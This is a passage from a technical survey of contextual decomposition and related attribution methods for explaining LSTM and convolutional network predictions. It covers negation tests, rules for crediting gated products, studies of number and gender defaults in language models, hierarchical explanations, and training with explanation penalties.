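The negation test is the only one of the 2018 tests that directly examines the interaction score. Murdoch and colleagues used the grammatical structure of the SST reviews to collect phrases of fewer than ten words in which a negating expression came before something positive or negative. Their eleven negating words included "not", "never", "lacks" and "remotely". "Isn't a bad film" is a positive negation, because the whole phrase has a positive label, and "isn't very interesting" is a negative one. For each phrase, they subtracted the CD scores of the negating term and the part it negated from the CD score of the whole phrase.

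Only occlusion could serve as a comparison, because the other methods score a phrase by adding up the scores of its words. For those methods, subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the whole always gives zero.

With CD, the interaction scores of positive and negative negations formed two distinct groups. Both lay towards the edges of the distribution of interaction scores for all phrases of fewer than five words, so negations had unusually strong interactions. With occlusion, the two groups overlapped around zero, and many negations were indistinguishable from ordinary word combinations. Murdoch and colleagues present these results as plots and give no error rates.

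Murdoch et al. conclude that the LSTM had learned a mechanism for negation, but their evidence is not fully independent of the phrase tests. In a positive negation, the whole phrase is positive and the negated part is negative. If CD scores both correctly, subtracting the part's score from the whole phrase's score gives a positive number unless the score of "not" cancels it. Good phrase scores are therefore enough to separate positive from negative negations, even if the cross-terms in the gates don't correspond to how the LSTM computes negation.

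CD also gives a vector for each phrase, the own part $\beta_T$ before the classifier turns it into a score. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over every occurrence of a word or two-part interaction and looked for close neighbours. The interaction "not bad" was close to "never dull" and "never fails", and "not entertaining" was close to "not funny" and "not engaging". These neighbours are sensible, but the LSTM was trained only to classify sentiment as positive or negative, so phrases with the same sentiment should be close anyway.

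All the tests suit CD in some respects. Many sentiment words keep the same polarity across contexts, so the score of a phrase "by itself" has a clear meaning. Negation is a strong interaction between neighbouring words with a predictable sign. The models had one layer and two classes, and the reviews tested were short, even when the dataset's typical review was not. None of the tests checked whether CD scores predict how the LSTM's output changes when the words change. Jumelet and colleagues also regret that the comparisons left out relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network under fixed sharing rules. A version for LSTMs had existed since 2017. It gives all the credit for a gated product to the signal and none to the gate.

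## Which factor of a gated product gets the credit, 2017 to 2019

Relevance propagation and CD both have to divide the product of a gate and a signal among the words that contributed to the two factors. CD does this during the forward pass, and relevance propagation does it during a backward pass. Bach and colleagues introduced relevance propagation in 2015 for networks without gates. It divides the logit of one class among the neurons that produced it, then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons one layer down, and so on until it reaches the words. Each step preserves the total relevance except for what the biases absorb, so the word scores add up roughly to the logit. One backward pass scores every word in the sentence, whereas CD needs a separate pass for each word.

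Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, explains the rule for weighted sums with the example of a worker who has two jobs. Income after tax is a nonlinear function of total pay, but it seems natural to divide it in proportion to the gross pay from each job. For a neuron with the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j ,$$

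where $R_j$ is the relevance that has reached neuron $j$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The nonlinear function that follows the sum passes its relevance down unchanged.

A product $z_g z_s$ of a gate and a signal has no such proportions. If either factor is zero, the product is zero whatever the value of the other.

### Four rules for the product

By 2019 researchers had tried four rules for assigning a product's relevance to its gate and signal. The table applies them to the cell that processed "not good", where the gate was 0.5 and the signal 0.762, and to the same cell with the signal's sign reversed. The product's relevance equals its value. Each entry gives the gate's relevance, then the signal's.

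| Rule | Gate's share | 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.381 | 0.5 × (−0.762) = −0.381 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | $0$ | 0 and 0.381 | 0 and −0.381 |
| Equal shares | $\tfrac12$ | 0.190 and 0.190 | −0.190 and −0.190 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}$ | 0.151 and 0.230 | 0.728 and −1.109 |
| Proportional to size | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}$ | 0.151 and 0.230 | −0.151 and −0.230 |

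Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed assigning all of a gated product's relevance to the signal. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the layer above and passes little on to the signal.

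A later book chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), adds a derivation. It models the relevance of the product as $\sigma(u_g)\tanh(u_s)\,c$, where $u_g$ and $u_s$ are the net inputs of the gate and the signal and $c$ is a constant. It divides this quantity by starting from a nearby point where the quantity is zero and finding which variable has to change to reach the actual input. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the starting point must have $u_s = 0$, and the nearest such point has the same $u_g$ as the input. Only the signal changes between the two points, so only the signal receives relevance. The first-order Taylor approximation used here is exact if the signal has no tanh. With the tanh it overshoots, giving $0.5c$ instead of $0.381c$ when $u_s = 1$ and the gate is 0.5.

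The derivation amounts to comparing the actual product with a baseline in which the signal is absent but the gate keeps its present value. The baseline (2, 0) had the same effect on the product $x_1x_2$, where the second feature received the full 6.

*RUDDER* (2018), a reinforcement learning method, introduced the rule of splitting the credit equally between the two factors. The equal shares are the Shapley values of the product when the baseline for both factors is zero, and each share is half the score that gradient times input assigns.

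The proportional rule, which Ding and colleagues used in 2017 to study machine translation, applies the rule for sums to products. It is harder to justify for products, because adding the factors together gives nothing meaningful. Halving a gate and doubling its signal leaves the product unchanged but moves credit to the signal. When the two factors have opposite signs, the denominator can come close to zero and the shares become very large, as in the last column of the table. Taking absolute values prevents these very large shares, but rescaling the factors still moves credit between them.

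In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared the four rules and CD by deleting words. They used a bidirectional LSTM (which reads each sentence forwards and backwards) trained to sort SST reviews into five classes. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences, in order of relevance, and measured the change in accuracy on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and occlusion-guided deletion scores 100. When they removed the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences, signal-takes-all scored 97, CD 92 and the proportional rule 15, while the other two rules were no better than random. When they removed the least relevant words from misclassified sentences, signal-takes-all scored 49, CD 36 and the other rules 11 or less. Of the four rules, only signal-takes-all also passed their tests on simple arithmetic.

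*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gives gates no relevance, citing evidence that the method otherwise works poorly on LSTMs. Part of the problem may be how relevance passes from a gate to the words. The rule for sums divides it in proportion to each word's part of the gate's net input, which is zero when the gate is half open. In the "not good" gate, the parts were 1 from "good", −2 from "not" and 1 from the bias. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a relevance of 0.190 would become about 190 for "good", −381 for "not" and 190 for the bias. Equal shares may therefore have failed the deletion test as much because of the rule for sums as because gates received some credit.

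### When the gate carries the information

In the "not good" cell, signal-takes-all assigns 0.381 to "good" and nothing to "not". The score for "good" accurately reflects what entered the cell. But without "not", the cell would have gained 0.671, and neither score shows that "not" caused the difference.

Whether this matters in practice depends on where a trained network represents negation. In the same five-class model, Arras and colleagues collected 213 two-word phrases in which a negation preceded a positive word and the model predicted "negative". The average scores for the class "negative" were 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. Since the gates received no relevance, the 2.5 must have reached the negation through the signals. The network had evidently learned to store negation in the content of its cells and did not rely on gates alone. In phrases like "not very good",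 the scores were 2.74, −0.34 and −2.00, so the score for "very" had the same sign as the score for the word it strengthened.

In their 2017 study, Arras and colleagues had found a similar pattern in single sentences. When the class to explain was "very negative", "not" and "n't" received positive relevance before words like "funny" and "good", and negative relevance before "waste" and "horrible". A rule that ignores gates can therefore still show some effects of context. It misses only the part that runs through the gates, but one cannot tell from the scores how large that part is.

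The choice of rule was decisive in one experiment by Arras and colleagues, who trained an LSTM to predict the total reward in a simple game. A player moves left or right along a line, and coins earn a reward only if the player has already picked up a moneybag. The LSTM learned to store the moneybag in memory and use that memory to open the input gate of a coin counter. Under signal-takes-all, the coins received all the relevance and the moneybag none, although no coin counts without it. Equal shares and the proportional rule both gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it, but a little relevance remained in the network at the first step. These results illustrate the mechanism clearly, but only in individual games.

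The network in this experiment was already designed to make relevance propagation easier. As in *RUDDER*, it had no forget or output gate, and the current input could enter the cell only through the signal, not through the gate. But the gate still received the network's memory of earlier inputs, and information about the moneybag reached the gate through that memory.

No rule has worked best in every architecture. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies signal-takes-all to attention, which means treating the attention weight as a constant. In *MambaLRP* (2024), Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues got better results with equal shares for Mamba's gates, and *RelP* (2025) uses equal shares for the gated layers of Qwen2 and Gemma 2.

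### Generalised CD

The effect that signal-takes-all misses does appear in the 2018 version of CD, as the −0.321 in the remainder of "good". Jumelet and colleagues considered this way of dividing credit too strict for a language model, which has to predict the next word at every position. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb's form depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when a verb is due. If those words open a gate and release the information that the subject is plural, the original CD assigns the release to the remainder, and "boys" loses credit for information it supplied.

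Jumelet and colleagues' generalised CD lets users choose which cross-terms to assign to the phrase. The original CD assigns it five of the fifteen. Jumelet and colleagues add $f_\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$ and $i_\gamma \odot g_\beta$, in which the phrase supplies the signal and the context supplies the gate. They leave out the reverse cases, $f_\beta \odot \gamma^c_{t-1}$ and $i_\beta \odot g_\gamma$, in which the phrase supplies only the gate. They took this asymmetry from the signal-takes-all rule. Following Singh and colleagues (2019), they also add the product of the two biases, $i_b \odot g_b$, at steps where the current word belongs to the phrase.

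With these additions, the terms of the own part combine into

$$\beta^c_t = f_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_\beta + i_\beta \odot g_b + \mathbb{1}[x_t \text{ in phrase}]\; i_b \odot g_b .$$

In the first two terms, the parts of each gate again sum to the whole gate. A signal from the phrase is now multiplied by the full gate value, regardless of what opened or closed the gate.

The "not good" cell shows the drawback. The own part of "good" becomes 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.381, while the own part of "not" stays at zero and that of the pair at 0.381. The interaction score therefore changes from −0.321 to zero, which makes generalised CD with these terms a poor tool for finding negations that act through a gate. Jumelet and colleagues did not use the interaction score, since their purpose was to trace which words a prediction draws on.

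The adjustable choice also lets them study the biases, which they call intercepts to avoid confusion with prejudice. They compare three selections of cross-terms:

- The subject alone: the own part of the subject noun, as in the equation above.
- The biases alone: every word counts as context, and the own part starts from the biases and the network's initial state.
- The subject without biases: the own part of the subject noun, minus every product that has a bias as one of its factors.

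### Singular as the default

Jumelet and colleagues applied these selections to Gulordava and colleagues' language model, a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained on Wikipedia. The test sentences, from Lakretz and colleagues, each break off before a verb. The model is right if it scores the correct form of the verb, singular or plural, higher than the wrong one. For each selection, Jumelet and colleagues compared only the selected part of the two scores.

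The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The figures in brackets leave out the final bias, a constant that the model adds to the logit of each word in its vocabulary.

| Subject | Noun or name in between | Full model | Subject alone | Biases alone | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | none | 100 | 73.3 (91.3) | 97.3 (100) | 69.7 (86.3) |
| Plural | none | 100 | 100 (100) | 32.7 (7.7) | 100 (100) |
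| Singular | singular noun | 99.2 | 93.0 (99.7) | 99.8 (99.8) | 72.7 (88.7) |
| Singular | plural noun | 87.2 | 90.3 (99.3) | 98.8 (99.8) | 60.5 (83.5) |
| Plural | singular noun | 92.0 | 100 (100) | 0.0 (0.0) | 100 (100) |
| Plural | plural noun | 99.0 | 100 (99.3) | 7.0 (0.5) | 99.8 (100) |
| Singular | name | 99.3 | 97.7 (91.3) | 99.4 (100) | 76.2 (90.9) |
| Plural | name | 68.9 | 98.3 (98.2) | 1.3 (0.0) | 99.9 (99.9) |

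A plural subject's contribution alone predicts the plural verb in at least 98% of sentences. When a name comes between the subject and the verb, it does much better than the full model, presumably because the selection removes the distraction. In the simplest sentences, a singular subject's contribution alone predicts the singular verb only 73.3% of the time, although the full model is always right. The biases alone nearly always favour the singular, whatever the subject. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model treats singular as the default and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural.

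Verb frequency does not explain this default, because the plural forms in the test were more than five times as common in the training text as the singular ones. Part of the plural count may come from infinitives, which usually have the same form as plural verbs in English. The final bias reflects this difference in frequency and is higher on average for the plural forms.

Without the final bias (the bracketed figures), the contribution of a singular subject alone favours the right verb in 91.3% of the simplest sentences, and in 86.3% even without any products that involve a bias. This suggests that singular nouns do carry evidence for singular verbs, but that it is often too weak to overcome a final bias towards the plural. The biases inside the LSTM may partly serve to cancel that final bias.

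The "biases alone" selection can include some effects of words. It uses the same asymmetry as the other selections, so when a word opens a gate on a signal that comes from a bias, the bias gets the credit. Number information that acted only through gates would count as part of the biases. Such information can't have had much effect in this model, because the biases favoured the singular even after plural subjects. The percentages also describe parts of a single computation. Jumelet and colleagues write of a causal relation between plural subjects and verbs, but nobody removed the other parts and reran the network.

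Hao studied the same language model with signal-takes-all but emphasized different findings. Hao scored each word's contribution to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and checked how often the subject had the largest absolute score. Across ten sentence types, the model tended to be more accurate where this happened more often, with a correlation of 0.65. Hao concluded that the model finds the subject and matches the verb to it. But even in the simplest sentences, such as "The senators laugh", the subject had the largest score only 65% of the time. In the rest, the largest score went to "The", the only other word before the verb, even though "the" carries no information about number.

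Hao explains the determiners by proposing that "the" acts on the noun that follows. The combined relevance of the two words was roughly 0.29 times the relevance of the noun, plus a constant. The scores of determiners and nouns also tended to have opposite signs, with a correlation of −0.73. If "the" scales down the effect of its noun, a separate additive score for "the" misleads in the same way as a separate score for one factor of a product.

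The two studies are compatible because Hao ranked only the words, and such a ranking cannot reveal a default encoded in the biases. A third study gives a reason not to read too much into the asymmetry. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) used gradients to trace the subject's influence and found it concentrated in two neurons. Lakretz and colleagues had labelled one singular and the other plural because switching them off hurt performance on different sentences. By the gradient measure, both neurons were influential whether the subject was singular or plural.

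### Masculine as the default

For pronouns, Jumelet and colleagues used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", followed by "he" or "she". Either pronoun may be correct, so they measured how often "he" scored higher than "she" over 500 sentences for each combination of male and female nouns.

The full model always scored "he" above "she" in sentences with two male nouns, but did so in only 1.2% of sentences with two female nouns. Yet in those female-noun sentences, the subject's own part favoured "he" 77.2% of the time and the object's own part 88.8%. The final bias explains most of this. It is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", so a female noun has to raise the score for "she" by 1.66 more than the score for "he" to make them equal. Two female nouns together usually raised it enough, but one often did not. Without the final bias, the two figures fall to 0.8% and 1.2%. The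 biases inside the LSTM also favoured "he". Even when Jumelet and colleagues left out the final bias, they did so in more than 92% of sentences of every type.

The score for "the subject alone" also depends on context, which it is supposed to exclude. A female subject's own part favoured "he" in 77.2% of sentences when the object was female and in 29.2% when the object was male, a difference of 48 points.

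Jumelet and colleagues then replaced the nouns with stereotypically male or female jobs, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The full model preferred "he" in all sentences with two stereotypically male jobs and in 84.6% of those with two stereotypically female jobs. In the latter, the subject's own contribution still favoured "he" 75.6% of the time without the final bias. The model thus treated jobs like "doctor" as male but did not treat jobs like "nurse" as female. In this case the default matches the training text, where "he" is nearly four times as common as "she".

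### The place of the bias

All these figures come from a corrected version of the study. Like Murdoch and colleagues, Jumelet and colleagues had originally put the bias first in every order when they linearised a gate. They noticed the effect of this choice only after peer review, then recomputed everything with all possible orders and reported both sets of results.

The choice of order changes the credit even when two terms are equal. Suppose a word and a bias each add 2 to the net input of a tanh, so the output is $\tanh(4) = 0.999$. If the bias always comes first, it receives $\tanh(2) = 0.964$, and the word receives the remaining 0.035. If the calculation averages over both orders, each receives 0.500. Putting the bias first gives it almost all the credit because it is added while the tanh is still steep. It also makes the bias's contribution the same whatever the words are.

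The correction had its largest effect on the results for the subject without biases. The share of correct choices rose from 7.7% to 69.7% in the simplest singular sentences, and from 12–15% to 60–77% in the other singular sentences. A singular noun by itself had seemed to favor a plural verb when the bias came first, but with all orders it favors a singular verb in most sentences. The corrected paper still describes a strong preference for plural verbs without the biases, but its new figures no longer support this for singular subjects.

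In the simplest singular sentences, the score for the subject alone fell instead, from 100% to 73.3%. The subject's own part includes its products with the biases, and those products presumably shrank along with the biases' contributions.

Other findings hold under both versions. The biases alone give the correct prediction in at least 97% of the singular sentences and at most 33% of the plural ones. A plural subject alone gives the correct prediction at least 98% of the time. With the final bias included, the biases alone favour "he" in every pronoun sentence. So the model still defaults to the singular and to "he" after the correction, as Jumelet and colleagues say, but the estimates of how much the biases and the noun each contribute to a prediction do not hold.

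Averaging over all orders may not be right either. Jumelet and colleagues call its contributions unbiased because it treats every term the same, but a bias differs from the other terms because it is present for every input. Putting the bias first measures each word's effect from the gate's value with no input, a state the network can at least approach. Averaging over all orders includes cases in which a word acts on a gate without its bias, which never happens in the trained network. Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first because it gave better results on sentiment, but those results don't prove that this order describes a language model correctly. Changing the biases themselves and rerunning the network would give an answer that doesn't depend on the order, but neither study did this.

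## Extension to image networks and to hierarchies of features, 2018 to 2021

The rules for LSTMs do not cover convolutional networks, which were the standard models for images in 2018. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it computes a weighted sum of the values under the filter and adds a bias. A ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero, and a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Features interact in these steps even though none of them multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, because whether a pixel's contribution passes through a ReLU can depend on the rest of the image.

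Two 2018 papers extended CD to convolutional layers. *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (Godin, Demuynck and colleagues) applies it to networks that read words letter by letter and predict grammatical properties such as number and gender. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu) applies it to image classifiers as well as text models, and adds a procedure for choosing which groups of features to show.

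### Rules for convolution, pooling and ReLU

Godin and colleagues stayed close to the LSTM rules. They split the filter's weighted sum into a part from the chosen letters and a part from the others, and kept the bias separate. They linearised the ReLU as Murdoch and colleagues had linearised the tanh, by averaging each term's contribution over all orders of the terms, and then added the bias's contribution to the remainder.

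To check the method, they put an artificial character in front of Spanish words as a clue to whether the word was singular or plural. When the clue was perfect, the network classified every singular word correctly, and the artificial character always had the highest CD score in the word. When the character was equally common in both classes, the credit moved to the word's own letters. This shows that CD can find a single decisive character, but the test does not involve any interaction.

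Singh and colleagues started from similar rules and found that they performed badly on deep networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made two changes. The first concerns the bias. Instead of giving it all to the remainder, they divide it in proportion to the size of the two parts of the weighted sum. If $u = W\beta_{i-1}$ is the part that layer $i$ receives from the group and $v = W\gamma_{i-1}$ the part from everything else, then

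$$\beta_i = u + \frac{|u|}{|u| + |v|}\, b, \qquad \gamma_i = v + \frac{|v|}{|u| + |v|}\, b .$$

If the chosen region contributes 3 to a sum, the rest of the image −1 and the bias 2, the region receives three quarters of the bias. Its part is then 4.5 and the remainder is −0.5, which add up to the total of 4. When the region is the whole image, it receives all the biases, so its score equals the full logit. In the LSTM version, the product of two biases stayed in the remainder even when the chosen group was the whole input.

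The second change replaces the averaging rule for the ReLU with

$$\beta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}+\gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}) .$$

The group's part is now what the unit would output if it received only the group's input, and the remainder is the rest of the unit's actual output.

Both groups handle max-pooling by finding the position with the largest total value and taking the own part and the remainder from that position. Suppose one position has an own part of 5 and a remainder of −4, and its neighbour has 1 and 2. The totals are 1 and 3, so the neighbour's values, 1 and 2, are used. Taking the maximum of each part separately would give 5 and 2, which do not add up to 3.

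The evidence for the two changes is a set of heat maps for a few photographs. Splitting the bias made the maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming extremely large in areas that should not have affected the prediction. Neither change made much difference in the smaller networks that Singh and colleagues trained on SST and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They don't explain why the first rules broke down in deep networks. One possible reason is that averaging can give a group a negative part after a ReLU, which the network itself never produces there, and every later layer then has to process that value. They chose the rules because the maps looked sensible, but a map can highlight the right object without correctly describing how the network recognised it.

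### When groups cancel

The new ReLU rule gives odd results when the inputs from a group and from its surroundings have opposite signs. Suppose a unit receives 2 from the group and −3 from the rest of the image. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0. The rule still assigns ReLU(2) = 2 to the group's own part and 0 − 2 = −2 to the remainder. The table compares this rule with averaging over orders, ignoring the bias. Each entry in the last two columns gives the own part, then the remainder.

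| From the group | From the rest | Unit's output | Averaging over orders | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 1 and −1 | 2 and −2 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 and 2.5 | 0 and 2 |

If the unit feeds a logit with a weight of 1, the group in the second row gets a CD score of 2, although the unit adds nothing to the logit. Occlusion would score the group at 0, because the unit would still be off, at −3, if the group were removed. A high CD score in an image network means that the group would have supported the class by itself, but the group may not have influenced the actual prediction.

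The group that switches the unit off has an own part of 0 in the third row, just as "not" did when it closed the gate on "good". The suppression appears only when both groups are scored together. The pair's own part is 0, so the interaction score is 0 − 2 − 0 = −2, which equals the four-term difference with a zero baseline. Under the averaging rule, the two groups would score 1 and −1, and the interaction score would be 0. The new rule therefore fixes a gap in the LSTM version, whose interaction score could miss interactions that arise in the tanh.

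This brings CD close to a simpler method that Singh and colleagues call build-up, which sets everything outside the group to a reference value and runs the network. The remaining differences are that CD uses the pooling positions selected in the full image and gives the group only a share of each bias. In their illustrations, the activations under the two methods look similar in early layers and diverge in later ones. They did not include build-up in their study with human subjects, so it remained unclear for images too how much the decomposition adds to running the model on the group alone, a question the 2018 tests had left open.

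### Building the hierarchy

CD can score any group of features, but someone has to choose the groups, and an image has far more possible patches than a sentence has phrases. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), the main proposal of Singh and colleagues, builds groups up from single features and shows the result as a tree, with a CD score for a given class at each node.

1. Compute the CD score of every single feature and put the features in a queue, highest score first.
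2. Take the top groups out of the queue and add them to the tree. A setting, 95 for images and 90 for text, determines how close to the highest score a group has to be.
3. For each group taken out, form candidate groups by adding one neighbouring feature, meaning an adjacent word or an adjacent pixel.
4. Put each candidate in the queue, ranked by its own CD score minus the score of the group it grew from, and return to step 2.

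For sentiment analysis, the procedure stops once it has selected all the words. For images, it stops after a fixed number of rounds and then merges the remaining groups one by one, using the same ranking. On ImageNet, starting from single pixels would take too much computation, so the procedure starts from 14-by-14 superpixels, blocks of pixels that are each treated as one feature.

Singh and colleagues call the ranking score in step 4 the CD interaction score, but it differs from the 2018 score of that name, which subtracts the scores of both parts. Suppose a phrase scores 1, the next word scores 3, and the two do not interact, so together they score 4. The 2018 interaction score is 0 (4 − 1 − 3), while the step 4 score is 3 (4 − 1). ACD can therefore join a word to a phrase because the word has a high score, even if the two do not interact. A reader can still tell the difference if the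 tree also shows the added word's own score.

One example is a film review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive. ACD's tree gave "a great ensemble cast" a positive score and a longer phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, a negative one. When the two phrases joined, their combined score was positive, which suggests that the LSTM had learned a wrong interaction between them. In another example, an image network correctly recognised a hockey puck. ACD found one patch on the puck and another on the player's skates, and "puck" scored higher than the other classes only after the patches merged. The network had apparently learned that skates are evidence for pucks, which would mislead it on a picture of skates alone.

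ACD expands a group only by adding neighbouring features, so the puck and the skates could merge only because their patches grew until they touched. For the same reason, ACD cannot group two distant words, such as "either" and "or", without including every word between them. This limit keeps the search manageable, but it excludes the long-range interactions that Saphra and Lopez studied with CD.

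Another way around the limit is to change what counts as a feature. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes TRIM, a method that rewrites the input in other terms, such as the frequencies in an image, and computes CD scores for those. A single frequency involves every pixel. In 500 simulated datasets where one frequency determined the label, CD failed to rank that frequency first in 0.4% of cases, compared with 4.0% for SHAP and 4.2% for integrated gradients. Only one frequency mattered in each simulation, so the results provide little evidence about interactions between frequencies.

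The clustering works with any method that can score a group of features, not just CD. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) found that ACD's scores for an LSTM agreed less well with human phrase labels than the original CD's scores did. They then reused the clustering with their own scores.

### The study with human subjects

Singh and colleagues tested whether ACD helps people judge a model. Their subjects were eleven graduate students at their own institution who had all taken a machine learning class. The study covered SST, MNIST and ImageNet and compared ACD with CD, integrated gradients and occlusion.

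In the first task, the students had to pick the more accurate of two models. One was the original and the other was a copy with some of its weights randomly shuffled, which lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on SST, from 97.7% to 79.6% on MNIST and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet. Each question showed them explanations of two predictions, one that only the first model got right and one that only the second got right, so they could not just choose the model with the correct answer. Each student made 36 comparisons, three for every combination of method and dataset.

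On SST, the students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. On MNIST, all the methods did about equally well. On ImageNet, only ACD beat chance, but its leads over the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15, which Singh and colleagues describe as only suggestive. With 33 answers for each method on each dataset, the study could detect only large differences. It gives no clear evidence that the hierarchy helps beyond the CD scores it contains.

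The second task produced stronger results. The students ranked four explanations of the same correct prediction by the better model according to how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on SST and ImageNet, with p-values below 0.005, and averaged 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet. On MNIST, it differed significantly only from occlusion. But this task measures how convincing the explanations are. The students never ranked explanations of the weakened model, so the results cannot show whether ACD would also have made them trust an unreliable model.

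### Stability under adversarial changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a network misclassify it. Singh and colleagues measured how much such a change alters the ACD tree. They ranked the pixels of an MNIST image by when they entered the tree, did the same for the perturbed image, and correlated the two rankings. They averaged the results for the original class and the new, wrong class. For comparison, they ran the same clustering with occlusion scores instead of CD scores. Each figure is an average over 100 predictions.

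| Attack | Correlation with CD scores | Correlation with occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| FGSM | 0.590 | 0.131 |

The trees built with CD were much more stable under every attack. Singh and colleagues conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of an image and largely ignores spurious noise. This would be a clear advantage if the noise did not affect the network, but the attacks succeeded because it did. When a tiny change to an image switches the prediction from 0 to 6, a faithful explanation should show what changed. The correlations compare only the order of the pixels, so the scores in the tree may have changed considerably while the order stayed similar. Still, the test does not distinguish an explanation that captures the essentials from one that is insensitive to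 what the network does.

### Training with a penalty on CD scores

CD scores can also serve to change a model. If a network relies on a feature it should ignore, its developers can train it to keep that feature's score near zero. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call this contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). They minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1 .$$

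The first term is the usual prediction error for the network $f_\theta$ on input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The second compares the CD scores of selected groups $S$ with target values $e_{i,S}$ that the developers supply, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Earlier methods penalised the gradient of the output with respect to the unwanted features, so training required the gradient of a gradient. CD computes its scores during the forward pass, so first derivatives are enough, and developers who retrain only the last layers of a network can leave the earlier ones out of the calculation. The savings in time and memory depend on leaving out those earlier layers. When Rieger and colleagues trained a whole small network, an epoch took 17.1 seconds with CDEP and 11.2 seconds with RRR, the simplest gradient penalty, and CDEP also used more memory.

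Their test on coloured digits uses CD's ability to score groups. They gave each digit class in MNIST its own colour for training and inverted the colours in the test images. Since a single pixel reveals colour but not shape, they penalised the CD scores of single pixels so that the network would have to rely on combinations of pixels. The ordinary network classified 0.2% of the test images correctly, which shows that it had relied almost entirely on colour. CDEP raised this to 31.0%, averaged over thirty runs. RRR stayed at 0.2%, and a penalty on expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, reached 10.0%, the level of random guessing. CDEP's improvement was partial, since a network that used only shape would have classified nearly all the digits correctly.

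The benefit was much smaller on medical images. In a public collection of skin photographs, about half of the benign cases show a coloured patch next to the lesion and none of the malignant ones do, so networks learn to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks malignant cases above benign ones, from 0.87 to 0.89. Removing the images with patches from the training data, without adding a penalty term, gave 0.88.

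In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) independently tested CDEP and five other methods on images of digits with a misleading grey square in one corner. With masks that marked the square, CDEP raised test accuracy by 18.2 percentage points. With arbitrary masks, used as a sanity check, it still raised accuracy by 17.8 points. On a similar dataset of clothing images, the gains were 18.4 points with correct masks and 12.2 with arbitrary ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than the information in the masks, perhaps from a general limit on how strongly the network can respond to small groups of pixels. They conclude that CDEP presumably fails the sanity check. CDEP also could not correct a network that had already learned to use the square, which four of the other five methods could. On a later version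 of the skin data, none of the six methods improved accuracy.

The idea of training on explanations has outlasted CDEP. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) applied it to classifiers that treated any mention of a group, such as a religion, as a sign of hate speech. It penalised the importance that the classifiers gave to group names, measured with one of the scores that Jin and colleagues had developed as an alternative to CD. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) cited Rieger and colleagues as an example of guidance by fixed annotations, and proposed training a second network to produce the masks.

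Newer experiments with other attribution methods show a problem similar to the one with arbitrary masks. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) measured how sensitive trained models were to changes in spurious and relevant features. On skin images, one penalty made the model nearly unresponsive to both, cutting its sensitivity to spurious features from 0.423 to 0.0017 and to relevant features from 0.45 to 0.002.

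Penalizing a model's explanations can change them without changing its behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the classical objective as a prediction loss plus a loss on the explanation, the same form that Rieger and colleagues used. This form does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives an example of a trained image classifier whose heat maps centred on the object, as intended, but which still predicted the class associated with the background during training. Some of the explanation-guided methods in its comparison did worse than ordinary training.

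## The dependence of phrase scores on surrounding words, 2019 to 2020

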